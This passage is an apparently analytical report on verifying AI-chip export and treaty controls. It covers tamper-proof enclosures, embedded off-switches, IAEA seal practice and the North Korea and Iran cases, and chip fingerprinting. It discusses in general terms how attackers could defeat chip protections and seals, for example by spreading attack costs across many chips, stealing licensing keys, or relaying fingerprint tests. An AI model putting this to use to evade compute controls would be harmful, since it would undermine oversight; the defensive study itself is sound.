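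The version that Petrie and Aarne develop furthest makes the guarantee processor an *interlock*, meaning that every instruction and piece of data has to pass through it. This design requires little knowledge of the AI chip's internal workings, so it could suit chips from several companies. However, the guarantee processor has to handle a very large flow of data. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all the traffic on an H100's fast links to other chips would take about 3% of the chip's computing power, and encrypting its memory traffic about 11%, though specialised circuits could be more efficient.

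Ansari finds the enclosed processor easier to protect than security circuits scattered over a chip, but points out that it creates a single point of failure. He considers it an open question how much routing everything through that processor would reduce performance. He puts flexHEG in his "requires R&D" category, for ideas that are plausible but have no working prototype. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype, but it monitors a chip's power consumption and does not control its data. They and their co-authors are confident that some version of flexHEG is feasible, but concede that early versions may have to compromise on security.

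The time it would take is also uncertain. Petrie and Aarne guess that manufacturers would need one to four years to build flexHEG into the designs of all the leading chips. Older chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop being useful for the most advanced AI work. The total of 3.7 to 7.9 years overlaps with the range derived from the CNAS estimate. Because Petrie and Aarne hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027, they also considered retrofitting. Engineers could replace the network interface controller, which connects a chip to the rest of the data centre, with one that also acts as the guarantee processor. This would be quicker, but an owner could more easily separate an added component from the chip, so it would also need an added enclosure.

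### Heat, repair and cost

IBM's 4770 uses at most about 23 watts. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, roughly fifty times as much, and all of that heat has to cross the security boundary.

The enclosure's boundary can go between the chip and its cooling plate, but then it has to be extremely thin and conduct heat very well. If the cooling plate goes inside the enclosure, air or liquid has to get in and out. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing the air through a metallised foam, which leaves no straight path for a probe, and using radio waves to check that the foam keeps its shape. For liquid cooling, they suggest a closed loop inside the enclosure that passes its heat to a second loop at the wall, so that no pipe enters from outside. Neither proposal comes with test results on an enclosed AI chip. O'Gara and colleagues note that most research on tamper protection concerns smart cards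 and other low-power devices, and expect adapting it to take substantial work.

Repair is difficult because the sensors cannot distinguish a technician opening the enclosure from a thief. If each enclosure holds one chip, the operator can discard a failed unit. An enclosure around a whole rack is easier to design and cool, but more of its parts will fail, and anyone who gets in reaches all the chips. Designers could include spare chips and leave broken ones in place. Petrie and Aarne think this would suit Nvidia's NVL72, a rack of 72 chips that communicate through central switches. It would be harder with Google's chips, which pass data from neighbour to neighbour, so one dead chip interrupts the route.

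False alarms are more costly when the response is permanent. Suppose 100,000 enclosed chips each have a one in a thousand chance per year of destroying themselves by mistake. The operator would lose 100 chips a year, or about two a week. Leading data-centre accelerators sell for tens of thousands of dollars. At 30,000 dollars each, the loss would be 3 million dollars a year on hardware worth 3 billion. The operator could absorb that, but interruptions to training runs that use thousands of chips at once might cost more, as O'Gara and colleagues warn.

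Petrie and Aarne guess that buyers would ordinarily consider a 1 to 2% increase in overall cost a significant burden. The threshold might rise to 5% if the law required the hardware, and to 20% if the developer's leaders strongly supported it. Designers can treat these figures as a budget, but nobody knows yet what the enclosures would cost to make.

### Off-switches throughout the chip

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes building the protection into the chip's own circuits instead of an enclosure, which avoids most of the trouble with heat and repair. Petrie's design spreads thousands of small *security blocks* across the chip. Each block does a simple but necessary job, such as adding numbers or routing data, and stops when its usage allowance runs out.

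The allowance is zero whenever the chip powers up, and each block checks its own licences using the signatures and random numbers described earlier. If the owner disconnects the chip from the network or hides it abroad, licences stop arriving and the chip stops working. Because the chip switches off by default, it needs neither a battery nor an intrusion sensor.

Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need fewer than 400 million, or less than 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the useful circuits beside them. Petrie notes that the parts of an advanced chip are smaller than the most common circuit-editing tools can resolve. He designed the blocks mainly to stop a secret billion-dollar project outside government from unlocking 10,000 chips or more, and he considers resisting a state that works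 openly a more ambitious test.

The blocks don't protect a signing key, so they can't by themselves make a chip's reports about its location or workload trustworthy. Ansari also notes that the blocks are exposed across the chip's surface, with no single tamper-proof boundary around them. Petrie suggests adding an ordinary secure enclosure as one of several further defences.

Chip designers would also have to fit thousands of extra blocks into layouts that are already difficult, and a flaw in the blocks could disable a legitimate customer's chips. Each renewal involves only about ten kilobytes of random numbers, but the operator of an isolated data centre may object to sending out any data it can't read. Nobody can add the blocks to existing chips. Ansari puts this design, like flexHEG, in the "requires R&D" category.

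### The cost of attacking one more chip

A chip that protects itself has to withstand the best attacker who might get hold of one, even if most smugglers are far less skilled. That attacker can turn a method into instructions or a machine that others can use on more chips. The exporter may not find out. If the method copies a chip's key, the "all OK" signals will continue. Even an exporter who does find out can't strengthen an enclosure that is already abroad.

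The cost per chip is therefore the cost of developing the attack, divided by the number of chips the attacker uses it on, plus the cost of carrying it out on each chip.

Suppose an attacker spends 20 million dollars developing a method and then 1,000 dollars applying it to each of 100,000 chips. Development adds 200 dollars a chip, so the total is 1,200 dollars a chip, or 4% of the price of a 30,000-dollar chip. That is far too little to deter such an attacker, so the protection fails NIST's test, which compares the cost of an attack with its payoff.

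The attack's cost per chip depends heavily on how many chips are attacked. It would be 21,000 dollars for 1,000 chips, which might deter a small smuggler, but 1,020 dollars for a million. For 100,000 chips, making the method ten times as expensive to develop would raise the cost per chip only to 3,000 dollars, while making it ten times as expensive to apply would raise it to 10,200 dollars.

Defenders of unaided hardware reply that good designs raise this second cost. A separate key in each chip forces the attacker to repeat the delicate work on every chip. Attacks that sometimes destroy the chip are more expensive still. If the attack in the example ruins one chip in ten, and each lost chip is counted at 30,000 dollars, the cost per working chip rises from 1,200 to about 4,600 dollars. If it ruins every second chip, the cost is 32,200 dollars, more than the price of a new one.

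Slow attacks help the defender in a similar way. Suppose an attacker had to disable 5,000 of Petrie's security blocks on each chip and needed one minute per block, a made-up figure. One machine would take three and a half days per chip. A hundred machines working around the clock would need more than nine years for 100,000 chips, while O'Gara and colleagues assume that an AI chip is in use for about three. They also suggest varying the designs so that a method that works on one kind of chip fails on the others. New generations of chips could have the same effect if designers fixed known weaknesses each time.

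This supports Ansari's view that physical attacks on individual chips don't scale, but only as long as the attacker can't avoid the slow step. A flaw that made every security block accept a false licence would cut days of work to minutes, which is why Petrie wants to mix several block designs and several kinds of cryptography in each chip. An attacker who stole the licensing authority's private key wouldn't need to tamper with the chips at all, so Petrie proposes dividing control of the key among several parties and using different keys for different batches.

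The calculation also assumes that the attacker wants computing power and so needs many chips. An attacker who wants to steal a model may need to break only one, in which case a high cost per chip gives little protection. In the flexHEG design, each chip in a cluster holds the keys to data that other chips send it, so one compromised chip could read those transmissions and possibly forge them.

Nobody has published the cost of opening an enclosed AI chip, because no such product exists to test. O'Gara and colleagues recommend testing current anti-tamper techniques on hardware with the size, power consumption and packaging of AI chips, and expect this to be hard without the chipmakers' help. Researchers who can't get that help could start with FPGAs, chips whose circuits users can reconfigure after manufacture.

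## What nuclear inspectors have learned from seals

Nobody has yet run a programme of seals on AI chips, but nuclear inspectors have relied on seals since the 1960s. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons use their uranium and plutonium only for peaceful purposes. The IAEA reports that its staff carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 sites in 2024. The countries own the material and control the buildings, and at most sites the inspectors are away most of the time. A country with a data centre covered by a treaty on AI chips would be in much the same position.

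### How a seal preserves a measurement

A seal does not show what is inside a container, so inspectors have to verify the contents before they attach one. They count the items, weigh them, and measure their radiation or send samples to a laboratory. Then they close the container and run a wire or cable through the fastening, so that nobody can open it without breaking the loop or the seal that joins its ends. They record the seal's location and unique features.

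On a later visit, the inspectors look for damage to the container and the seal, and compare the seal's features with the record. If everything matches, they can rely on the original measurement instead of repeating it. The IAEA calls this *continuity of knowledge*, an unbroken record showing that nobody has altered or swapped an item since the last check. Checking a seal takes minutes, whereas remeasuring everything in a large store could take days.

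Cameras provide a second record by photographing an area at set intervals, too short for anyone to remove a heavy container between two pictures. The IAEA also puts seals on its own equipment, including the cameras, as its *Small device big effect* explains. Where material would be very hard to measure again, such as spent reactor fuel inside a closed cask, the agency prefers two devices that work on different principles, so that one fault or trick can't defeat both. If a forklift tears off a seal, inspectors can check the pictures, but if those are missing too, they have to measure the material again.

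### The seals in use

The traditional IAEA seal is a copper and brass capsule. An inspector closes it by snapping a double cap onto a base, and both parts have unique markings on the inside, according to the IAEA. Nobody can read the markings while the seal is closed, so the inspector replaces the seal and brings the old one back to headquarters, where staff compare its markings with the original record. Staff may therefore discover a substituted seal only after the inspector has left the country.

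Inspectors can check other types of seal on site. The COBRA seal uses a cable containing many optical fibres. Closing the seal cuts some of them at random, so light shone through the cable produces a pattern unique to that seal. The inspector photographs the pattern at installation and at each visit. The IAEA reports using about 2,000 COBRA seals a year, typically alongside metal ones for extra reliability.

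Inspectors can check a newer design, the field verifiable passive seal, on site with a handheld device instead of sending it to Vienna. Nuclear Engineering International reports that when inspectors attach the seal, they take three reference photographs through a special lens and send them to the agency with details of the location. At the next visit they photograph the seal again and compare the images. The seal is made of aluminium and polycarbonate and needs no tools, battery or maintenance, according to an IAEA bulletin of October 2022. Engineers exposed prototypes to field conditions and extreme situations before the agency adopted the seal. Those trials are good evidence that it survives heat and rough handling, but only a trial against skilled attackers could show how well it reveals tampering.

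The agency also has electronic seals, which send pulses of light around a fibre-optic loop and log the time whenever the loop opens or closes. They suit containers that plant staff have to open between visits. Inspectors can compare the log with the plant's account of when and why someone opened the container. Electronic seals need power, and inspectors have to trust the electronics as well as the loop.

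### How often inspectors have to return

The interval between visits determines how long a theft from a sealed container can go unnoticed. The IAEA's *timeliness goals* tie that interval to the time a state would need to turn the material into a weapon. The agency measures material in "significant quantities", each roughly the amount from which a state might make one bomb. A significant quantity is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kilograms of the fissile isotope uranium-235. Uranium is highly enriched if at least 20% of it is uranium-235.

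These are the agency's long-standing figures:

| Material | Estimated time to convert it into bomb parts | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as a pure compound | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in spent fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

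The conversion times are based on the worst-case assumption that the state already has the secret facilities it needs, has practised on substitute materials, and has built and tested the rest of the bomb, according to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. The agency may accept longer detection times where it has concluded that a state has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

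Even so, the goals are a compromise. A state that took highly enriched uranium metal the day after a monthly visit could finish shaping it for a weapon before inspectors returned and checked the seal. Governments would still learn of the theft much sooner than from an annual visit, and a state can't be sure its preparations will go as smoothly as the worst case assumes.

The IAEA's inspection goal has two components, timeliness and quantity. The quantity component is how much checking inspectors need to do over a period, usually a year, to conclude that no significant quantity is missing. According to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, the agency gives quantity more weight in practice, and missing either target is not in itself evidence of cheating (FDD 2017). A late visit leaves inspectors less certain, and they have to report that without accusing anyone.

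### What happened when laboratories attacked seals

In the 1990s a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory began testing how well seals withstood attempts to defeat them. The physicist Roger Johnston founded the team and led it until 2007, when he moved to Argonne National Laboratory. The team defined defeating a seal as opening and reclosing it without the inspection procedure in use detecting the tampering. Cutting a seal off doesn't count, because the inspector will see that it is gone.

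Johnston, Garcia and Grace (1995), in *Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals*, examined 79 seals that use no electricity, some of which governments were using or considering for nuclear security and arms control. The team defeated all 79 quickly and with simple means. Johnston and Anthony Garcia's *Vulnerability Assessment of Security Seals* (1997) covered 94 seals, including electronic ones, with the same result. The samples probably overlap, so adding them together would count some seals twice.

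*Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) covers 198 more seals, from cheap and low-tech to expensive and high-tech. The researchers demonstrated 289 attacks, at least one for each seal, and defeated every seal quickly with methods available to almost anyone. Expensive seals did not do reliably better than cheap ones, and high-tech seals were no harder to defeat than many of the low-tech ones.

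A success rate of 100% over that many designs is strong evidence that a seal's price and sophistication are poor guides to its security. It is weaker evidence about a whole inspection system, because the researchers could practise on as many seals as they liked and did not face the other obstacles at a nuclear site, such as a camera, an inspector who might arrive early, or a fresh measurement of the contents. A cheat has to get past all of these on the first real attempt. But a state has more time, money and equipment than the laboratory team needed.

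All three studies found that small changes to a seal, or to the way people use it, could often greatly improve security. By 2002 Johnston and colleagues had concluded that users almost never made these changes.

### Using seals well

In *How to Choose and Use Seals*, an article in a US Army logistics magazine, Johnston and Warner (2012) mainly argue that a seal is no better than the procedures around it, from purchase and storage to inspection, reporting and disposal. A modest seal with good procedures may detect tampering better than a sophisticated one with poor procedures.

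Johnston and Warner say there is no best seal, because the choice depends on the likely attacker, the container, the budget, and the people who will do the work. Installers and inspectors will resist a complicated or awkward seal. The purchase price matters less than the cost of installing, inspecting and removing seals and training staff to do so. Each seal needs a unique identifier, and the buyer should make the manufacturer promise not to sell duplicates, then test whether it keeps the promise. Johnston and Warner found that manufacturers often break such promises.

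Unused seals need protection, with a named person responsible for them, because an attacker could practice on a spare. Used seals need the same care, and keeping them for a time lets a laboratory examine them if questions arise. The list of seal numbers and the device that reads the seals are as sensitive as the seals. Installers should check every side of the container, since a seal on the door won't reveal entry through a hole in the back.

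When discussing inspection, Johnston and Warner emphasize training most. Inspectors can detect tampering reliably only if they know which attacks are likely on a given type of seal and what signs those attacks leave. They need to practise on seals that someone has actually attacked, some crudely and some with skill. They should also compare each seal side by side with an untouched one of the same kind, because people are fairly good at spotting differences between two objects but bad at remembering exact details. Checking that the seal is present and has the right number does little to catch a careful attacker.

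Reporting a suspicious seal causes delays and annoys superiors, so inspectors may keep quiet about doubts they can't prove. Johnston and Warner recommend taking such hunches seriously, including deliberately altered seals in routine inspections, and rewarding the people who catch them. These tests also measure how often inspectors miss tampering, which a treaty body would badly want to know about its own staff.

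They are most negative about adhesive labels, including those that show a word such as "VOID" when peeled off. After studying hundreds of labels, they concluded that these do not generally provide reliable tamper detection. This matters for AI chips because a sticker would be the easiest seal to put on a server.

Official practice has changed slowly since the first tests. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued guidance on seals for nuclear material in December 2010. A new version of the international standard for freight seals came out in 2011, but Johnston and Warner thought it would make matters worse by spreading confused terms and false confidence. The IAEA's newer seal shortens the wait for a result and lets the inspector make a photographic comparison instead of relying on memory, which fits Johnston and Warner's advice.

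Johnston has also proposed a principle he calls "anti-evidence", in which a seal starts with a secret and erases it the moment someone opens the seal. An ordinary seal has to acquire a mark when someone opens it and keep that mark until an inspector comes, which gives the attacker time to remove it. With an anti-evidence seal, the attacker has to restore information that no longer exists. The key-wiping enclosures described in the previous section work similarly, except that here an inspector would come to check whether the secret was still there.

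### North Korea cuts the seals

Under the Agreed Framework, an October 1994 deal with the United States, North Korea froze its plutonium programme at Yongbyon. IAEA inspectors stayed there to monitor the freeze with seals and cameras. The most dangerous material was about 8,000 spent fuel rods in a pond. The rods held enough plutonium for roughly half a dozen bombs.

The freeze lasted until late 2002. That October, American officials accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, another route to a bomb, and the United States and its partners then stopped the fuel oil deliveries they had promised. On 12 December North Korea announced that it would restart its plants and asked the IAEA to remove the seals and cameras. Between 22 and 24 December North Korean staff cut the seals and disabled the cameras. North Korea ordered the inspectors out on 27 December, and they left on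 the 31st. On 10 January 2003 it announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1970 agreement under which most countries have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons.

That October, North Korea said it had finished extracting the plutonium from the rods. It tested its first nuclear weapon on 9 October 2006.

The seals worked as intended. The rods stayed in storage for eight years, and when that changed, the IAEA knew within days. Other governments had months to act between the breaking of the seals and the separation of the plutonium, but they didn't manage to reverse the state's decision. Seals could not have done more once the state no longer cared about being detected.

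The enrichment dispute also showed that seals at Yongbyon could not reveal work at a place the inspectors had never visited. In November 2010, North Korea showed visiting American scientists an enrichment plant whose size suggested that the programme had been under way for years. A treaty on AI chips would have the same weakness if a state kept an undeclared data centre.

Inspectors returned to Yongbyon in 2007 under a new agreement. In April 2009 North Korea ended cooperation again, and the inspectors removed their seals, switched off their cameras and left.

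### Iran and the loss of continuity

Iran's case is more complicated, because the inspectors lost access in stages, and partly because of a war.

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers let the IAEA use seals, cameras, sensors and daily visits, and included a procedure for investigating suspected secret sites. CNN's *Cameras disabled, inspectors blocked* (2026) calls it the most intrusive monitoring scheme in the world. The United States left the deal in May 2018, but Iran kept meeting the access and enrichment requirements until mid-2019. In July 2019 the inspectors reported that Iran had exceeded its uranium stockpile limit. Iran was breaking the limits openly, and the monitoring still let the IAEA measure by how much.

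Iran cut back monitoring in February 2021, when it stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which had given inspectors access to places beyond its declared nuclear sites. Cameras at workshops that make centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, went on recording for a while, but Iran kept the recordings. In June 2022, after the IAEA's board criticised it, Iran removed 27 cameras and other equipment installed under the 2015 deal. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, warned that within three or four weeks it would become impossible to restore continuity of knowledge.

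That warning concerned the centrifuges. Once the agency had no record of how many Iran was making, it could no longer calculate how many should exist. Even returning to every known workshop would not reveal how many machines had gone elsewhere in the meantime. Inspectors still visited the declared uranium under Iran's older safeguards agreement. Until June 2025 the agency inspected sites in Iran almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026).

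On 13 June 2025 Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its verification work when the attacks began and withdrew all its inspectors by the end of the month for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. Iran and the agency agreed on new procedures in Cairo on 9 September, but Iran declared them terminated on 20 November, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026). By late February 2026 inspectors had visited every unbombed facility at least once, except a power station in early construction that held no nuclear material. Iran had not let them into any of the bombed facilities.

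The bombed facilities mattered most. The agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% when the attacks began. That contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. The timeliness goal for such material is one month, so the agency told Iran at the end of July 2025 that a check was already overdue. It later saw, in satellite pictures, vehicles regularly coming and going at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of its highly enriched uranium. The agency couldn't tell from the pictures what the vehicles were carrying.

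On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the IAEA stopped work there for a second time. In early June it inspected the nuclear power plant at Bushehr, the only facility it had reached since those attacks, according to its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). It still had no access to the centrifuge workshops. On 9 September its board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the UN Security Council, for the first time in 20 years.

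Grossi wrote in a report of 13 November that the agency had lost continuity of knowledge over the highly enriched uranium more than a year earlier and could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of it. The report suggested small steps that would let inspectors return gradually, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (2026). Six days later the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of stonewalling, Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*. Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, replied on 29 November that the agency had no business demanding inspections while it refused to condemn the attacks, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026).

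Seals in the tunnels may still be intact, but nobody outside Iran can know until an inspector sees them. If inspectors return, they can weigh and analyse the uranium again. Finding all 440.9 kilograms would settle most of the question about that stock, but if any were missing, they would have to work out whether Iran had moved it or the bombs had scattered it.

Iran has accused the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes. Whatever the merits of that charge, a future chip agreement would have to address the fear behind it. An enemy could use the chip register that inspectors need to choose which buildings to bomb. A state that expects an attack therefore has a reason to refuse inspections even if it isn't cheating.

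A former IAEA official and a former American diplomat also told CNN that the agency had sometimes played down problems with Iran for political reasons, partly to avoid confrontation. These are anonymous recollections, but they describe the same pressure that Johnston and Warner saw on seal inspectors at a loading dock, where reporting a doubtful seal creates trouble for everyone above the inspector.

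### Carrying the practice over to chips

Like nuclear inspectors, chip inspectors would need to check an item before sealing it. They would need to confirm that each chip is the right model and in its original condition. Otherwise, they could seal a chip that had already been swapped or altered. The best time to check is at the factory or on delivery, before the owner has been alone with the chip.

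The advice on procedures needs little change for chips. Inspectors could keep control of the reference photographs and the readers, train on samples that a hostile team has altered, and test one another with planted fakes. This work can begin before engineers have settled on the best indicator for a chip. Negotiators would also get an early idea of how much tampering a trained inspector misses.

The number of chips is a bigger difficulty. If an inspector needs five minutes to examine one seal, checking 100,000 chips individually would take more than 8,300 hours, about four years of work for one person. If each seal covered a rack of 72 chips, one person could check all 1,400 or so seals in three weeks, but one undetected opening would expose every chip in a rack. Inspectors could also examine a random sample of seals, as nuclear inspectors do at large storage sites.

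Most of the containers that the IAEA seals stand still, whereas AI chips run hot and technicians regularly need to reach the equipment around them. A nuclear reactor is a closer comparison because its core is also in constant use. Operators open the reactor only every year or two to refuel it, so inspectors can seal it in between and be there when operators open it. A data centre could similarly save repairs for scheduled openings and rely on spare chips in between.

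Replacing chips would keep breaking the chain of records. If 5% of 100,000 chips failed each year, technicians would replace about 14 a day, too many for a foreign inspector to watch. The operator would have to keep every failed chip until someone could examine it, because otherwise it could report working chips as broken and take them away. The whole stock also turns over within a few years as new models arrive, so an agreement might require more effort to record arrivals and departures than to inspect the chips that stay in place.

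Chips do have one advantage over uranium, in that they are easier to account for. Uranium in an enrichment plant flows through pipes as a gas, and measurements of it have small errors, so the plant's records never exactly match the amount measured. Chips are separate objects that a register can list one by one, so nobody can attribute a missing chip to measurement error.

Timeliness goals, which set how quickly inspectors should detect a violation, would need a new basis for chips. A state that breaks a seal on nuclear material may need months to make a weapon. A chip can do forbidden work the same day someone removes its restrictions, so the goals should depend on how long that work takes. A large training run may last weeks or months, so monthly visits could catch one before it ended. Running an existing model takes no preparation, and a visit a month later would come too late to prevent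 it.

A gap in inspections would also do more lasting damage with chips than with uranium. Inspectors can still weigh uranium when they return, but a chip that spent six months training a forbidden model looks the same afterwards as one that stood idle. They could find out what the chip had done only from a log that it had signed as it worked, and they could trust the log only if the seal was intact and they were confident that the seal would have shown any tampering.

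## Making tampering with an AI chip visible

To detect tampering later, an inspector has to start before the chip is put into use. The inspector first confirms that the chip is genuine and records a feature of it that is hard to copy. The chip is then fitted with an indicator, such as a seal or an enclosure, that will show interference. A log records the chip's movements from factory to rack, and at each visit the inspector reads the indicator again and compares it with the record.

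No agreement has yet put such a procedure into practice. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Seven include on-site inspectors, seven a register of chip locations, and five tamper-proof cameras. The paper's tables have no row for seals or tamper-evident enclosures. That may only reflect how the paper groups the measures, but few of the proposals seem to have worked out how an inspector would tell whether a registered chip had been tampered with.

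### Confirming that the chip is genuine

The quickest check is to have the chip run a calculation. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) proposes identifying the chip's model from tiny rounding differences in the results, which depend on the chip's design and software libraries. An owner then couldn't pass off an older model as a new one. The check can't distinguish two chips of the same model, though, and someone could alter a chip's licence lock without changing its arithmetic.

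Finding an alteration inside the silicon requires a microscope and a reference image of the unaltered chip. Such images exist outside the manufacturer, including the optical and electron-microscope images of the H200's silicon and packaging in Yole Group's commercial report *NVIDIA GPU H200 Hopper*. Capturing images this detailed normally requires taking the package apart, so inspectors could examine only a sample of chips this way.

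They would then have to decide whether the images match the approved design. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists this comparison between a scanned layout and the design code as an open research problem. Ansari cites an auditing framework that puts destructive testing of hardware samples at its highest level of assurance. The framework's designers say this level is not yet technically and organisationally feasible.

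Sampling is more likely to catch a change made to every chip than one made to a few. Manufacturers print all the chips of one design from the same set of masks, the stencils that define the circuits. A back door in the masks would be in every chip, so examining one chip closely enough could reveal it. Inspectors would be unlikely to find a change made to only fifty chips out of 100,000. They would also do better to choose the samples themselves at the factory than to accept chips the owner picked.

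### Recording an identity that is hard to copy

An owner could copy a serial number, so inspectors would do better to identify each chip by its hardware fingerprint, which relies on small manufacturing differences between chips.

Tee and Happel's fingerprint for the H200 comes from processors across the chip racing to add one to a shared counter. The order in which they succeed varies from chip to chip. The inspector supplies a number, called a seed, that determines which threads compete and how long each waits. A new seed produces a new fingerprint, so the owner can't replay an old one.

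Tee and Happel rented 24 H200s from a cloud service and ran the race ten times on each chip with each of two seeds. A run took about 2.9 seconds. They stored eight of the ten runs as the record and used the other two as the later check. A single run matched the right chip 98.8% of the time, and the better match of two runs was right every time. With so few chips, that perfect result is compatible with a true accuracy of 98.5%.

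If that lower figure held for 100,000 chips, 1,500 chips that nobody had tampered with would fail the check. An inspector's task is easier because the register lists which chip should be in each slot, so each chip needs comparing with only one record, but harder because months pass between readings. Tee and Happel say that researchers still need to find out whether the fingerprints survive transport, power cycles and temperature changes.

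Alpay and Başaran (2026), in *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40*, measured a different quirk, the time each processor on a chip takes to fetch data from shared memory. The L40, a data-centre chip, has 142 processors that share a large on-chip memory, and fetches took between 222 and 339 clock cycles depending on where the processor sits. Two L40s had almost identical averages, but their maps of fast and slow processors differed enough to tell the chips apart every time. An hour at full load didn't change a chip's map, which suggests that the maps are stable, but testing two chips isn't enough to show that every chip's map is unique.

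Both methods would catch an owner who swapped one chip for another. Neither team reports altering a chip to see whether its fingerprint changed, and there is no obvious reason why cutting a few wires in a licence circuit would affect a race between processors elsewhere on the chip. Until someone tries this, the fingerprints are evidence of which chip is present, but not of whether it has been altered. An inspector would also have to disconnect the server from outside networks and run the test from a trusted computer, because otherwise the owner could forward the test to the real chip in another building.

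### Fitting the indicator

The candidates record different kinds of change, and none of them records everything.

| Indicator | Change it records | What the inspector needs | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seal on a board or server | Someone opened a lid or fastening | Access, a reference photograph and training | In daily use on nuclear material, not yet adapted to AI servers |
| Enclosure with an electrical or radio fingerprint | A hole, a cut, or a foreign object inside | A trusted reader and the first measurement | Prototypes; existing products protect much cooler devices |
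| Physically unclonable function in the chip | Damage to that circuit | Recorded answers, or a public key that matches the chip's | Common in small commercial devices; unproven as an indicator for a whole AI chip |
| Manufacturing-variation fingerprint | A swapped chip | Test software, a trusted computer and the first readings | Small tests in 2026 |
| Images of boards and packages | Added, missing, replaced or rewired parts | A camera or X-ray machine and earlier images | Mature equipment, with little data on how often it catches an attack |
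| Camera | People approaching or opening the equipment | Unbroken footage from a camera that nobody has altered | Standard in data centres |

Petrie and Aarne expect nuclear-style seals and round-the-clock cameras to be fairly simple to adapt, partly because data centres already have cameras. They concede that some older seals can be defeated, but think it would be hard to do this unnoticed on a large fraction of a data centre's chips. A loop of fibre-optic cable through a server's lid and frame would be a natural first attempt. The tests at Los Alamos are a reason to try defeating that seal before relying on it.

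Adding a second layer doesn't always give the inspector more evidence. Entrust's *Physical Security* describes a small device for storing cryptographic keys, with an epoxy-covered module inside a sealed case. Damage to the epoxy would be evidence of tampering, but the case hides it. For both layers to provide evidence, a treaty would have to let inspectors periodically break the outer seal and fit a new one.

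An enclosure protects a whole surface, not just a fastening as a seal does. An inspector can also use the wire meshes and radio measurements described earlier as possible triggers for self-destruction, taking readings at installation and again at each visit. Petrie and Aarne think an enclosure made for inspection would probably be faster and simpler to build than one that responds to tampering, because it doesn't need a battery or a way to destroy the chip. They estimate that adapting existing methods would take 2 to 10 person-years of work, with a design ready to deploy in one to three years. They want an outside team to test the design by attacking it.

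Heat may be the hardest part of that work. An enclosure around a chip that gives off a kilowatt will expand and contract as the workload changes, and its electrical properties will drift. The device reading those properties has to tolerate the drift and still detect a small hole. TamperSec, where Happel works, says in a recruitment notice posted by jonathan h on LessWrong that its enclosures for AI hardware prevent even nanometre-scale changes to a chip. Independent tests would be much stronger evidence.

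Physically unclonable functions, which calculate a key from manufacturing variations, might also record tampering. Bellemare (2024), in *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs*, lists tamper evidence among their defining properties, meaning that altering the function's circuit will very probably change at least one of its outputs. A circuit in one corner of a chip may not reveal an edit in the opposite corner, however.

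Bellemare distinguishes strong functions, which can answer a huge number of questions, from weak ones, which can answer only a few. Strong functions would suit inspectors better because each visit could use a new question, but attackers have used machine learning to predict the answers of many such functions. Weak functions are already commonly used to generate keys in internet-connected devices. Their raw answers vary slightly with heat and voltage, so the circuit corrects small errors. That correction could also hide tampering that changes the answers only slightly.

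Circuit boards are easier to check by eye than chips. According to *SoK*, a survey of attacks on circuit boards (Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor, 2025), the features an attacker must change on a board are a hundred to a million times larger than those on a chip. Ordinary photographs show part markings and missing components, and X-rays show wiring and parts hidden between the board's layers. Inspectors usually need a trusted image for comparison, because data sheets allow too much variation in size and appearance. A photograph of the same board taken on the day it was sealed would work, if nobody had altered the board before then.

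The survey found little evidence of how well these methods work. Each team chooses its own test attacks and usually reports which ones its method caught. Few have measured how small a realistic attack can be or how much untampered boards vary. An X-ray of a server board may well catch an added chip, but nobody can yet reliably estimate the probability.

Cameras help inspectors monitor the chips between visits. They show when a technician opened a rack, but not what the technician did behind the open door. They also depend on power, light and storage that the owner supplies, so inspectors have to treat a gap in the footage much like a broken seal.

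Inspectors can seal chips, servers or racks. Sealing larger units takes fewer seals, but each repair then exposes more chips. For 100,000 chips, inspectors would need 100,000 seals on individual chips, 12,500 on servers of eight chips, or about 1,400 on racks of 72. If 5,000 chips fail each year and a technician opens one seal for each, sealing chips individually exposes only the faulty ones. The same repairs would expose chips 40,000 times with sealed servers and 360,000 times with sealed racks. With racks, technicians would therefore have an excuse to reach each chip between three and four times a year on average. Racks also contain many other parts that break. Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 holds 36 general-purpose processors alongside its 72 AI chips, according to VentureBeat, and replacing one of those processors or a leaking hose would mean breaking the rack's seal. If servers were sealed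 instead, an operator could swap out a whole server without opening it, but seven good chips would sit idle along with the bad one.

### Logging custody and reading the indicator again

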